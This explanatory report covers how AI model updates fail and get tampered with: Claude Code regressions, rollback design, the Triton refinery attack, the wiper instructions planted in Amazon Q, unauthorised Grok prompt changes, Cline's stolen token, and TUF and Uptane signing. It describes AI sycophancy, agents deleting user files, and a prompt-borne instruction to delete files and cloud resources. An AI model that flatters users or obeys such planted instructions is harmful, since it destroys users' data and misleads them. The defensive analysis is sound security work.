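On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. Its tests had shown that the lower setting made answers slightly worse but much faster. Users disliked the result, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

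On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to reduce computing costs. If a session had been idle for an hour, the harness was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug difficult to reproduce internally. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

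On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of the agent's messages. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests while removing one line of the prompt at a time, and one test showed a 3 percent drop in performance. They withdrew the line on 20 April.

Anthropic has promised to test every change to the Claude Code prompt broadly and on each model separately. It will gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality, with a soak period in which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely. More staff will also use exactly the version that customers have.

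Automated monitoring can reveal problems sooner than complaints do if it measures the right thing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in June 2025 the company rolled back a version of its o4-mini model within a week, after monitoring tools detected an increase in flagged content.

| Fault | Time until a fix or rollback | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | 5 days | User feedback and monitoring by staff |
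| More flagged content from o4-mini, June 2025 | Less than a week | Automated monitoring |
| Claude's misrouted requests, August 2025 | 30 days | User complaints, then an investigation |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | 34 days | User complaints |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | 15 days | User complaints, then an investigation |
| Claude Code's prompt line, April 2026 | 4 days | Broader tests during the same investigation |

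These are the companies' own accounts, and the table leaves out any fault that nobody noticed. Typical detection times could therefore be longer.

### What a rollback must restore

A complete rollback of a model covers at least five parts:

| Part | What can go wrong if it stays at the newer version |
|---|---|
| Weights | A fault that came from training remains. |
| System prompt | Instructions written for the newer model may make the older one worse. |
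| Safety classifiers | Classifiers tuned to the newer model may miss the older one's harmful answers or block its harmless ones. |
| Tool definitions | The older model may request a tool that no longer exists, or fill in its fields wrongly. |
| Stored memory | The older model reads notes that the faulty one wrote. |

The prompt matters because models respond differently to the same text. Anthropic added the line about message length for its new model, Opus 4.7, but the line also reduced the performance of the older Opus 4.6. OpenAI faced a similar risk in April 2025, when it wrote an emergency prompt to restrain the faulty GPT-4o. If OpenAI had left that prompt in place after the rollback, it would have been correcting the earlier version for a fault that version did not have.

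Memory is the hardest part to restore. ChatGPT can save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, and OpenAI's release notes show that the April update also changed when ChatGPT saved them. A note from that weekend might record that the user has a brilliant business idea, and the restored model would read this as a fact about the user. OpenAI observed that memory sometimes worsens sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither of its two accounts of the incident mentions checking the memories saved under the faulty version.

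Restoring an old copy of the memory would also delete useful notes from the same days. The operator can avoid this by labelling each note with the version that wrote it and reviewing only the notes from the faulty version. The operator can store each tested combination of the other parts as a single release. Knight Capital's rollback spread its fault because the restored code and the incoming orders did not belong to the same release.

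The operator also has to prevent the faulty version from being reinstalled. In one outage, OpenAI restored ChatGPT and other services by rolling back a faulty configuration. A bug in its deployment system left that configuration unblocked, and an automated process installed it again, causing a second disruption.

### What a rollback cannot undo

In July 2026, several users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, and one said it had deleted his company's entire production database. There was no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* (2026). Returning to an earlier model would not have restored the files, whatever the cause. One of the developers expected to be fine because he had backups.

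Advice is harder to reverse. If a person stopped taking a medicine because ChatGPT approved, restoring the previous model does not tell them that the approval was unreliable. An operator could search for conversations about medicines from the affected days and warn the users. But the operator would need to have recorded which version wrote each answer, and searching private health conversations raises a privacy problem.

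A fault can also persist in later models. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. A reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality caused this by accidentally favouring metaphors that mentioned them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the personality produced only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit more widely. OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model had the habit too, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. A tendency to endorse dangerous decisions could spread in the same way, so a developer that rolls back a model also needs to check the training data and reward signals of later models.

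### Setting the limits before the update exists

OpenAI decided whether to release the April update after it had seen the test results. Makers of medical AI in the United States can instead agree on limits for updates in advance with their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA published guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

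The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application for each. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) calls these changes pre-authorised.

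For example, a company might sell software that detects pneumonia in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated software still detects at least 92 percent of pneumonia cases in a fixed test set and wrongly flags no more than 15 percent of healthy patients. An update that detected 91 percent would fail, even if doctors preferred it. Extending the software to children would be outside the plan and need a separate review.

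The method is harder to apply to a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Pneumonia software has one task and mostly clear right answers, whereas people ask ChatGPT about almost anything. A plan also covers only the risks its writers think of. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so a plan written then would probably have set no limit on it either.

A plan could still have helped by listing the permitted changes. A new reward signal based on users' approval changes what the model learns to aim for, so a careful plan would have required a separate review before OpenAI added one. Limits set in advance would also make later trade-offs easier to judge. When Luna's HealthBench score fell by 2.2 points in October 2026, a published limit would have shown whether OpenAI had considered a loss that size acceptable before it knew the result.

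## Tampered updates: Triton, Amazon Q and Grok

Limits on updates, such as those the FDA approves for medical AI, only constrain people who follow the rules. An update channel also attracts people who break them, because a single change can reach every machine that gets its updates there.

In 2017, intruders installed malware in the emergency shutdown controllers of a Saudi refinery. In May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok without authorisation. In July 2025, an outsider got destructive instructions into an official release of Amazon's coding assistant. The refinery attack required specialised malware, but the harmful part of each AI change was written in ordinary English.

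### Triton in a Saudi refinery

A refinery usually has one set of controllers to run the process and another to stop it. The first adjusts valves, pumps and heaters. The second, called a safety instrumented system, detects dangerous conditions such as excessive pressure and automatically shuts the process down.

The safety system at Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea, used Triconex controllers made by Schneider Electric. Intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022). From there they reached the safety controllers and installed malware, later named Triton, that could rewrite the controllers' programs.

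On 2 June, Triton accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown. E&E News reports that Schneider Electric's specialists tested a controller on site and in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week. This gave the intruders two more months.

On 4 August the safety system shut the plant down again. Its controllers compare copies of their program running on several processors, and the copies no longer matched. This time investigators found the malware. The attack caused no physical damage, but the plant was down for ten days and lost about $938,000 in revenue, according to Idaho National Laboratory.

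The malware was discovered partly by luck. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware, so a better-written version might have stayed hidden until the intruders used it. The controllers' fail-closed design also helped, because it made them stop the plant when they detected an unexplained mismatch.

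While the intruders were installing the malware, operators saw alarms from the controllers but dismissed them, because their procedures required them to acknowledge such alarms only once a day. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022) notes that the refinery consulted cybersecurity specialists only after repeated failures. It recommends training operators to consider an attack as a possible cause when a safety system develops a fault.

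The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute and has charged one of its employees. According to the Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators designed the malware to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing to work normally. No court has tested these allegations.

### Why attackers target the stop mechanism

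Disabling a safety system does not by itself cause an accident, according to a US government analysis of Triton cited by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017). Safety controllers don't run the process, so a plant that is working correctly will keep working without them. But the malware could be very damaging, according to the analysis, if combined with a second attack on the process itself.

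Suppose that dangerous pressure builds up in a plant once every ten years, and that the safety system fails to respond one time in a thousand. The plant can then expect an accident once every 10,000 years. If an attacker secretly disables the safety system, it can expect one every ten years, even if the attacker does nothing else. An attacker who can also manipulate the process doesn't have to wait for pressure to build up. At Petro Rabigh, investigators concluded that the intruders had also reached the plant's control system.

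The loss of a stop mechanism is also hard to notice, which helps attackers. When a pump fails, output drops and somebody investigates, but a plant with a disabled safety system produces as much as before. An attacker who planned to misuse the invoice agent would have the same reason to disable its stop mechanism first.

### A key that software cannot turn

Each Triconex controller has a physical key switch and accepts a new program when the key is in the "PROGRAM" position. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* states that Triton could install itself only with the switch in that position. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only the controllers that staff had left in that position.

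The key is effective because an intruder on the network can't turn it, even with stolen passwords. They would need someone inside the plant to turn it at the right cabinet, which makes an attack much riskier and harder to repeat at other sites.

The protection depends on staff returning the key to its normal position after every change. Leaving it in "PROGRAM" is convenient for an engineer who expects to make another change the next day. The FBI recommends that plants control changes to the key position, regularly audit the keys and show operators an alarm whenever a controller is in "PROGRAM" mode. An alarm alone is weak protection, since operators at Petro Rabigh dismissed theirs. A switch that automatically returned to the protected position after an hour would work even if staff forgot to turn the key back.

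A key also doesn't help if an engineer turns it to install a program that somebody has already tampered with, because the controller will accept the program. Turning the key back later doesn't remove malware that is already running.

An AI operator could protect a stop mechanism in a similar way. The company with the invoice agent could keep its stop console's software on a separate computer whose storage has a physical write-protection switch. Or it could ask its bank to require a branch visit from anyone who wants to raise the agent's payment limit. Both arrangements are inconvenient, but the company would rarely need to change the software or the limit.

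### Destructive instructions in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that helps programmers write code and manage their cloud services. It is available as an extension to Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025) reports that users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times.

The extension's source code is in a public repository, where outsiders can propose changes for Amazon's staff to accept or reject. On 13 July 2025 an outsider added instructions for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the instructions to customers on 17 July in version 1.84.0.

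The failed control was a credential, a token used by the automated build system. *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), published by Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, explains that the token had more access than it should have had. The intruder obtained it and used it to put the change directly into the repository, and the build system automatically included the change in the next release.

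After security researchers reported the tampering, AWS revoked the token, removed the malicious text and withdrew version 1.84.0. It had released a clean version, 1.85.0, by the evening of 23 July. The tampered version had been available for about six days.

AWS says a syntax error kept the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems. The intruder told the news site 404 Media that the error was deliberate and that the intrusion was a warning about Amazon's security. *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) mentions claims by some users that the instructions did run, but without observable damage. Amazon's pre-release checks were not what prevented harm in any of these accounts.

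Customers had no obvious way to protect themselves. The usual security advice is to install software only from its official publisher, and version 1.84.0 came from Amazon. The malicious text was added before publication, so it passed through every later step as Amazon's own work. Fortune (2025) reports that the compromised version passed an Amazon check. A valid signature would not have helped, because Amazon would have been signing the tampered file.

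### How an English sentence can act as malicious code

A sentence such as "delete the user's files" is harmless text in most software, but in an agent it can have the same effect as a destructive program. The model may respond to the sentence by requesting the deletion, and the harness will execute the request with the user's own permissions.

It is also harder to detect than a destructive program. Security software often looks for files and patterns known from earlier attacks, but an attacker can word the same instruction in thousands of ways. A coding assistant's prompt may also mention deletion for legitimate reasons, such as explaining how to remove temporary files, so a filter that blocked every mention would keep the assistant from doing ordinary work.

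Unlike ordinary malware, these attacks can fail because the model refuses a destructive request or misunderstands it. But a vendor can't depend on refusal, especially when the instruction is in the product's own prompt, which models usually follow. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told SC Media that security teams need to see what agents do as well as what they say. Requiring the user to confirm deletions, as Yue's harness could have done, would limit the damage however an intruder worded the instruction.

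### Grok's system prompt

Grok answers questions from users of the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations, including one about business software. According to xAI, whose explanation VentureBeat reproduces, somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 that morning, instructing it to give a specific response on a political topic.

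xAI said the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompts. It did not say who was responsible, but it promised additional measures so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". This implies that an employee made the change, and that at least some employees had the technical ability to skip the review. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident in February. When users asked Grok about the May incident, it blamed a "rogue employee", but a chatbot's answer is no evidence of what happened inside the company.

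xAI promised two other remedies. It would publish Grok's system prompts so that the public could examine every change, and a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Less than two months later, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time the cause appears to have been an accident. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code that prepares Grok's input. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's finding that the update had reactivated a set of deprecated instructions, much as Knight Capital's update revived an abandoned function. According to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

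The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the bot, so the halt came at about 3 pm on 8 July. xAI says it noticed the bad answers that morning, so Grok probably kept posting for at least three hours afterwards. Disabling the bot before investigating would have inconvenienced X's users very little.

To find the cause, xAI's engineers tested which of Grok's instructions mattered. A statement quoted by Willison (2025) lists three: Grok should not be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, should reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. With these instructions, Grok matched the hatred in threads full of hateful posts.

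A reviewer could easily have approved the second and third instructions, which look like normal advice for a friendly chatbot. Their effect became obvious only when they were combined with particular posts. Reading a prompt is therefore a weak check unless someone also tests how the model responds to it.

### The prompt as an update channel

The Grok incidents show that an operator can change a model's behaviour for all its users by editing the prompt, without changing the weights. Prompt changes are also quick, which helped OpenAI reduce GPT-4o's flattery, but a bad change may reach every user before anyone has tested it.

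Companies may review prompts less strictly than code for several reasons. A prompt is plain text that any employee can read and edit. A misplaced character in a program often causes an error that blocks the release, whereas a model will run on almost any text. Staff may also consider a prompt edit too minor for full checks, much as CrowdStrike exempted its data files from staged rollout. The public evidence comes from a few companies, so it doesn't show how common weak review is. But xAI did have a review process for prompts, and its promise to stop employees from bypassing it suggests that they could.

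xAI's remedies in May concentrated on edits to the prompt. In the July incident, the harmful instructions arrived through a code update, so people comparing versions of the published prompt might have seen no change. A model may receive text from several sources, including a prompt file, code that adds instructions under certain conditions, tool descriptions and saved notes. Reviewers need to see all the text the model will receive, and the operator should compare what the model actually receives with the approved text while the system is running.

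### A stolen publishing token at Cline

In February 2026, a similar attack reached users of Cline, another AI coding tool. Cline is an open-source agent, and one version of it is available through npm, a public registry of software packages. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account.

At 3:26 am Pacific time on 17 February, somebody used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline, 2.3.0. It was identical to the previous release except that it also installed OpenClaw, the harness that Summer Yue was using when her agent deleted her email. Cline published a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code in the package, but whoever had the token could have used it to publish something much worse.

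Cline had a chance to prevent this, because a security researcher, Adnan Khan, had reported the underlying weakness on 1 January. An AI model that sorted messages from the public had far more access than that job required. The company did nothing until Khan published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the vulnerable system within half an hour and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the stolen one.

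The damage was limited because Cline used different credentials for different products. The intruder could not publish updates to the Visual Studio Code extension, whose tokens Cline had replaced correctly, or to a third product that had its own repository. Because Cline kept records, it could also check all its releases since December against them, and it found no other unauthorised version.

### Requiring a second person's approval

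Two-person approval means that no change takes effect until someone other than its author has approved it. The release system has to enforce this rule, because a policy that people can skip would not have stopped the change to Grok in May. Three details determine how well it works:

- The approval applies to one exact version. If anyone edits the text afterwards, the approval lapses.
- Automated accounts can't approve changes or write to the approved copy. Otherwise a stolen build token, like the one in the Amazon case, gets around both people.
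- The rule covers everything that affects the system's behaviour, including prompts, settings and the list of people who may approve changes.

A rough calculation shows the benefit of requiring a second person to approve each change. Suppose 200 employees can change a prompt, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of going rogue or losing control of their account. If one person can make a change alone, the chance of at least one bad change in a year is about 9.5 percent. If a bad change requires two such people, the chance falls to at most about 0.5 percent, assuming the cases are independent. But if honest reviewers approve half of all bad changes without reading them properly, it is still about 5 percent. Most of the benefit therefore depends on careful review, which a company will not get if it sends reviewers hundreds of trivial changes a day.

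The rule can also delay an urgent repair. A company can reduce the delay by requiring two people to install anything new but only one to halt the system or restore a version that two people have already approved. One xAI employee could then have switched Grok off on the morning of 8 July. The exception should exclude versions with known security flaws, to prevent rollback attacks.

Two-person approval doesn't help if the company's leaders want the harmful change, since they can tell both people to approve it. Publishing prompts lets outsiders object, but only if the published text is the text the model receives.

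### Limiting and revoking credentials

A long-lived token works until somebody revokes it, so a thief can wait for a convenient moment to use it. For each release, a build system can instead request a new credential that expires after perhaps fifteen minutes. If Cline had used such credentials, any that leaked before 9 February would have expired long before 17 February. The company has since stopped using long-lived npm tokens (The Hacker News, 2026), and each release now carries a cryptographic record of its source code and build process.

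Short-lived credentials don't help against an intruder who controls the build system, because the intruder can use it to issue new ones. Operators therefore also have to limit what each credential can do. Amazon's build system needed to read the source code to package it, but that doesn't require a token that can change the code.

When a credential leaks, the operator has to revoke it quickly and then try to use it to confirm that it no longer works. Cline now requires this kind of test instead of relying on a management page. The same test shows whether a halted agent has lost its access.

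Revoking a credential prevents further tampering but does not affect the copies customers have already installed. AWS told customers to remove every installation of version 1.84.0, including modified copies made by other developers. A harness could help by checking a list of withdrawn versions each time it starts and refusing to run if its own version is listed. The vendor would have to protect that list as carefully as its updates, since an attacker who could edit it could shut down every customer's agent.

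### Reviewing prompts as code

Operators can manage prompts the way software developers normally manage code, by keeping every version, recording who changed each line and running automated tests before a release. For the invoice agent, the tests might include a duplicate invoice, a bill from an unknown supplier and an invoice containing hidden instructions to change the bank details. If somebody added the line "treat regular suppliers as approved", the tests would show whether the agent had started paying duplicates.

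For a public chatbot, the tests should include hostile conversations, because Grok's instructions caused harm when the surrounding posts were already hateful. Testers should run them on the complete text the model will receive, including any instructions that code adds. A staged rollout would limit the effect of anything the tests missed, provided whoever made the change couldn't skip the stages.

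### Keeping the stop mechanism apart

Petro Rabigh's safety controllers were separate from the machines that ran the process, but the intruders could reach both through connected networks. Jeffries and colleagues recommend separating the safety system's network from the process network, and both from the office network. If other programs need data from the safety system, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets measurements out but no commands in.

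An AI operator can apply the same principle to accounts and permissions. The release system that updates the invoice agent should not have permission to change the stop console, its list of authorised users or the credentials the console uses to cut off the agent. The agent's harness can send its logs to the console, but the console should never execute anything they contain. Different people should approve changes to the agent and to the console, so that one compromised team can't alter both.

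Isolating a system makes it slower to repair. In June 2018 Schneider Electric released a version that fixed the weakness Triton had exploited, but in March 2022 the FBI warned that older versions were still in use. Staff may have to stop the plant and visit an isolated controller to update it. A stop mechanism that rarely changes should therefore be simple enough to need few repairs.

Some layers of protection need no software. Jeffries and colleagues mention pressure relief valves and safety circuits built from relays (electrically operated switches). A relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough, and an intruder on the network can't reprogram it. Jeffries and colleagues also advise plants to prepare for manual monitoring and shutdown in case the safety system is unavailable.

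## Authenticating updates: The Update Framework and model signing

Amazon and Cline both lost control of a credential that could change a release, and a signing key can leak in the same way. If a vendor signs every update with one key, a thief who copies it can send any file to every customer, and each customer's machine will accept the file as genuine.

The Update Framework (TUF) is a published design for update systems that limits what attackers can do with stolen keys. Work on it began in late 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel. They had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers, which install and update software. TUF works the same way whatever the files contain, so an operator can use it to deliver model weights or a system prompt as well as a program.

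### Four roles with separate keys

The Update Framework (TUF) divides authenticating an update among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own small list, which is sent separately from the update. The lists rely on hashes, which are short values computed from files' contents. Changing even one character of a file changes its hash.

| Role | What its list contains | Where its keys belong | What a thief could do with its keys |
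|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that customers' machines should trust for every role, including root | Offline | Replace all the other keys and take over the channel |
| Targets | The size and hash of every file that machines may install | Offline | Approve a malicious file, though delivering it normally takes the snapshot and timestamp keys too |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets list | Offline | Offer a wrong combination of genuine lists, if the thief also has the timestamp key |
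| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot list | Online | Hide new updates until the snapshot list expires |

An offline key is stored on a device without a network connection, such as a hardware token in a safe, so an intruder in the vendor's network can't use it. The timestamp key has to be online because an automated process signs a new timestamp list often, perhaps every few hours. It is the easiest key to steal, so TUF gives it very little power.

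### The client's checks

The client is the program on a customer's machine that fetches updates. It starts from a root list that came with the software, and performs its checks in a fixed order:

1. Root. The client looks for a root list numbered one higher than its own. It accepts the new list only if enough keys from the old list and enough keys from the new one have signed it. It repeats this until it has the latest list, and then checks that the list hasn't expired.
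2. Timestamp. The client checks the signature and the expiry date. Neither the timestamp list's own number nor the snapshot number it gives may be lower than the client has seen before.
3. Snapshot. The list must match the hash and number in the timestamp list, carry a valid signature and be unexpired. Every targets list that the client already knows must still appear, with a number at least as high as before.
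4. Targets. The client compares this list with the snapshot list and checks its signatures and expiry date.
5. The file. The client downloads no more data than the targets list allows and computes the file's hash. The installer can open the file only if the hash matches.

If a check fails, the client discards what it has received, abandons the update and reports the problem. Each kind of attack fails at a different point:

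| Attack | Example with the invoice agent | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Forged file | An attacker sends a version that pays the attacker's account | The signatures on the targets list and the file's hash |
| Rollback attack | An attacker sends a genuine old version with a flaw in its stop mechanism | The version numbers that the client remembers |
| Freezing on an old version | An attacker keeps resending today's genuine lists, so the client never learns of a repair | Expiry dates, especially the timestamp list's |
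| Mixing versions | An attacker combines the new harness with an old list of payment rules | The snapshot list, which records the lists that belong together |
| Endless data | An attacker sends a huge file that fills the disk | Size limits on every download |

TUF can't force an update through. An attacker who controls the client's network connection can always block new files, so TUF protects against freezing by making sure the client notices. If timestamp lists expire after a day, the client will notice within a day. A shorter lifetime gives an earlier warning, but it also makes a brief failure of the vendor's signing service look like an attack to every customer.

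An expired list stops further updates, but the installed version keeps running. The Update Framework lets the operator decide how to respond to an error. The company with the invoice agent might let it keep paying small bills while staff investigate, but pause the agent if the vendor has phoned or emailed about a serious flaw.

Checking expiry dates also depends on the machine's clock. If an attacker can set the clock back by a month, last month's lists look current. How to handle wrong clocks is still an open question in TUF's specification.

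### How many keys must sign

Each role can have several keys and a threshold, which is the number of keys that must sign a list before clients accept it. Suppose each key has an independent 5 percent chance of theft in a given year. With a single key, the chance that a thief can sign updates is 5 percent. If three people hold a key each and any two must sign, a thief needs at least two of the three keys. The chance of that is

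3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

or about 0.7 percent. In general, for n keys, a threshold of t and a chance p of losing each key to a thief, the chance that thieves obtain enough keys is

Σ (from k = t to n) C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k keys out of n.

A high threshold makes it more likely that lost keys will leave a vendor with too few to sign a repair. The table assumes that each key also has an independent 5 percent chance of being lost.

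| Keys | Signatures needed | Chance that thieves have enough keys | Chance that the vendor has too few left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

If every update must be signed with both of two keys, an attack using stolen keys is very unlikely to succeed, but one broken token blocks every update. Requiring any two of three keys is a better compromise for a small vendor.

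The assumption of independence is doubtful. The three keys may be on the same brand of token with the same flaw, in the same building, or set up by the same administrator. A thief who has one key also has a strong reason to go after a second. If there is an extra 1 percent chance that a single event exposes all three keys, the total risk rises from 0.7 percent to about 1.7 percent. Most of that risk comes from the shared event, so adding more keys of the same kind would hardly reduce it.

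If all the key holders sign whatever file the build system gives them, an intruder in the build system can collect every signature without stealing any keys. The key holders should therefore compute the hash on separate computers, and at least one of them should know what the release is supposed to change.

A threshold also helps the vendor recover from a theft. If a thief takes one of three root keys, the holders of the other two can sign a new root list that excludes it. The new list can also set a higher threshold. If the old list requires two signatures and the new one requires three, the new list needs signatures from at least two keys on the old list and three on the new one. A machine that has been switched off for a year can check each list in order, from the keys it knows to the current ones.

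If attackers obtain enough root keys to meet the threshold, the vendor can no longer repair trust through the update channel and has to reach each machine another way. TUF's specification advises vendors to assume then that the attackers have already installed malware on the affected machines.

### Rolling back without permitting rollback attacks

A client that rejects lower version numbers is protected against rollback attacks, but it also stops the vendor from returning to an earlier version. Vendors usually solve this by reissuing the old content under a higher version number. This is straightforward in TUF because the version numbers belong to the lists rather than to the files in them, so the same file can appear in list 11, disappear from list 12 and return in list 13.

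Suppose a vendor supplies the invoice agent to many companies. Targets list 11 contained a good release, but the release in list 12 pays some suppliers twice. Two of the vendor's three key holders sign list 13, which gives the hashes of the files from list 11. The vendor also signs snapshot list 42, and its automated service signs timestamp list 211. One customer's client last saw root list 3, timestamp list 210, snapshot list 41 and targets list 12. It now performs its checks:

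| Step | What the client finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No list 4 exists, and list 3 has not expired | Keep list 3 |
| Timestamp | List 211 has a valid signature and names snapshot list 42 | Accept, since 211 is above 210 and 42 is above 41 |
| Snapshot | List 42 matches its hash, has a valid signature and names targets list 13 | Accept, since 13 is above 12 |
| Targets | List 13 has two valid signatures and gives the agent's size and hash | Accept |
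| File | The downloaded file has the right size and hash | Pass the file to the installer |

Suppose an attacker wants to bring back the same old release to exploit a weakness in it. The attacker has stolen the timestamp key and signs a timestamp list numbered 211, which points to the genuine snapshot list 40. The signature is valid and 211 is high enough, but the client has already received snapshot list 41, so it rejects the older one. The vendor succeeds with identical files because its key holders have signed a new statement that the files are current.

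If the earlier release has a known security flaw, the vendor should correct it before reissuing that release, or repair the new one instead.

Collecting signatures from offline keys can also take hours. To save time, the key holders could sign the lists needed to restore the old release before the new one goes out, and keep them in a safe. A thief could use those lists to force a rollback, so they should expire early, and the key holders should destroy them once the new release has proved reliable.

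Because clients store version numbers, attackers can also block repairs with a fast-forward attack. An attacker who briefly has the snapshot and timestamp keys can publish lists numbered in the billions. When the vendor regains control and publishes snapshot list 43, clients reject it as a rollback attack. The Update Framework solves this through the root list. If that list shows that the vendor has replaced the timestamp or snapshot keys, the client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot lists and accepts the vendor's numbers again.

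### Uptane and the two repositories

Updating a car is harder than updating one program. A car contains many small computers, called electronic control units, that run parts such as the brakes and locks. Their software has to work together, and some of the units have too little memory or computing power to run a full set of checks. A car may also go months without a connection.

Uptane is a standard that adapts TUF's roles to cars, trucks and other ground vehicles. Its main addition is a second repository, or store of signed information. The Image repository holds the software and signed lists of all approved versions. The Director repository is connected to an inventory of vehicles and signs instructions for which versions a particular vehicle should install.

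The Director has to sign on demand, so its keys are more exposed. An intruder who took over the Director could choose among approved versions but couldn't add a malicious one, because the car's main computer also checks the Image repository's lists. Uptane is designed to defend against an attacker who controls only one of the two repositories.

Uptane requires the main computer to perform full verification. Smaller units may perform partial verification, and units that can't verify updates at all must not receive them over the air. Uptane also requires a secure way for the units to get the time, which addresses the problem of wrong clocks.

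A vendor of AI agents could use the same division. Its key holders would approve each release offline, and an online service would decide which customers received it and when. An intruder in the online service could disrupt a staged rollout by sending a new release to everyone at once, but could not send anything the key holders had not approved.

### What vehicle makers must do when an installation fails

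Uptane is a technical design that manufacturers can choose to adopt, whereas UN Regulation 156 is a legal standard for vehicle software updates in the countries that apply it. The regulation entered into force on 22 January 2021, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021). It requires manufacturers to protect the authenticity and integrity of updates and to show that they have a working system for managing them, but it doesn't prescribe TUF or any other method.

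That system has to cover much more than signatures. Before issuing an update, the manufacturer must identify the target vehicles, check that the update is compatible with their last known hardware and software, and look for effects on other systems.

If an installation fails or stops halfway, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. It may begin an update only if it has enough power to finish and, if necessary, to recover. If driving during the update could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle until the update is over. The manufacturer must also be able to tell the user whether the update succeeded.

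Manufacturers need the choice between restoring the old version and putting the vehicle in a safe state because some control units lack the storage to keep an old version. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), an Indian test agency's guide to a parallel national standard, says manufacturers should provide a safe state where rollback is impossible or undesirable. The vehicle might lose some functions in that state. ICAT also expects manufacturers to plan for failures such as a power cut, a lost mobile connection or a broken control unit. A broken unit may be unable to run the old version either, so the manufacturer has to explain how the vehicle would then reach a safe state.

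These recovery rules apply only when the installation itself fails. If a car successfully installs faulty braking software, the rules don't trigger a return to the previous version. The regulation relies on testing before release to keep faulty software out of cars.

Under the regulation, manufacturers can also label the software of each approved system with an identifier called an RXSWIN. According to ICAT, it should change only if a software change requires an extension or renewal of the vehicle's approval. An inspector can read it through the car's standard diagnostic port. In November 2025 the UN's vehicle forum adopted amendments to the regulation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, and the proposal behind them concerned these identifiers.

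An AI operator could use a similar identifier that changes whenever an update requires new safety tests. A new payment limit for the invoice agent would change the identifier, but correcting a spelling mistake in its reports would not.

### Signing AI models

The team that trains a model is often not the team that uses it. A company may download weights from a public platform, copy them between several servers and load them months later. Anyone with access along the way could replace a file.

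The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has developed a way to detect this. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the foundation's signing tool in April 2025. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the specification for the signatures.

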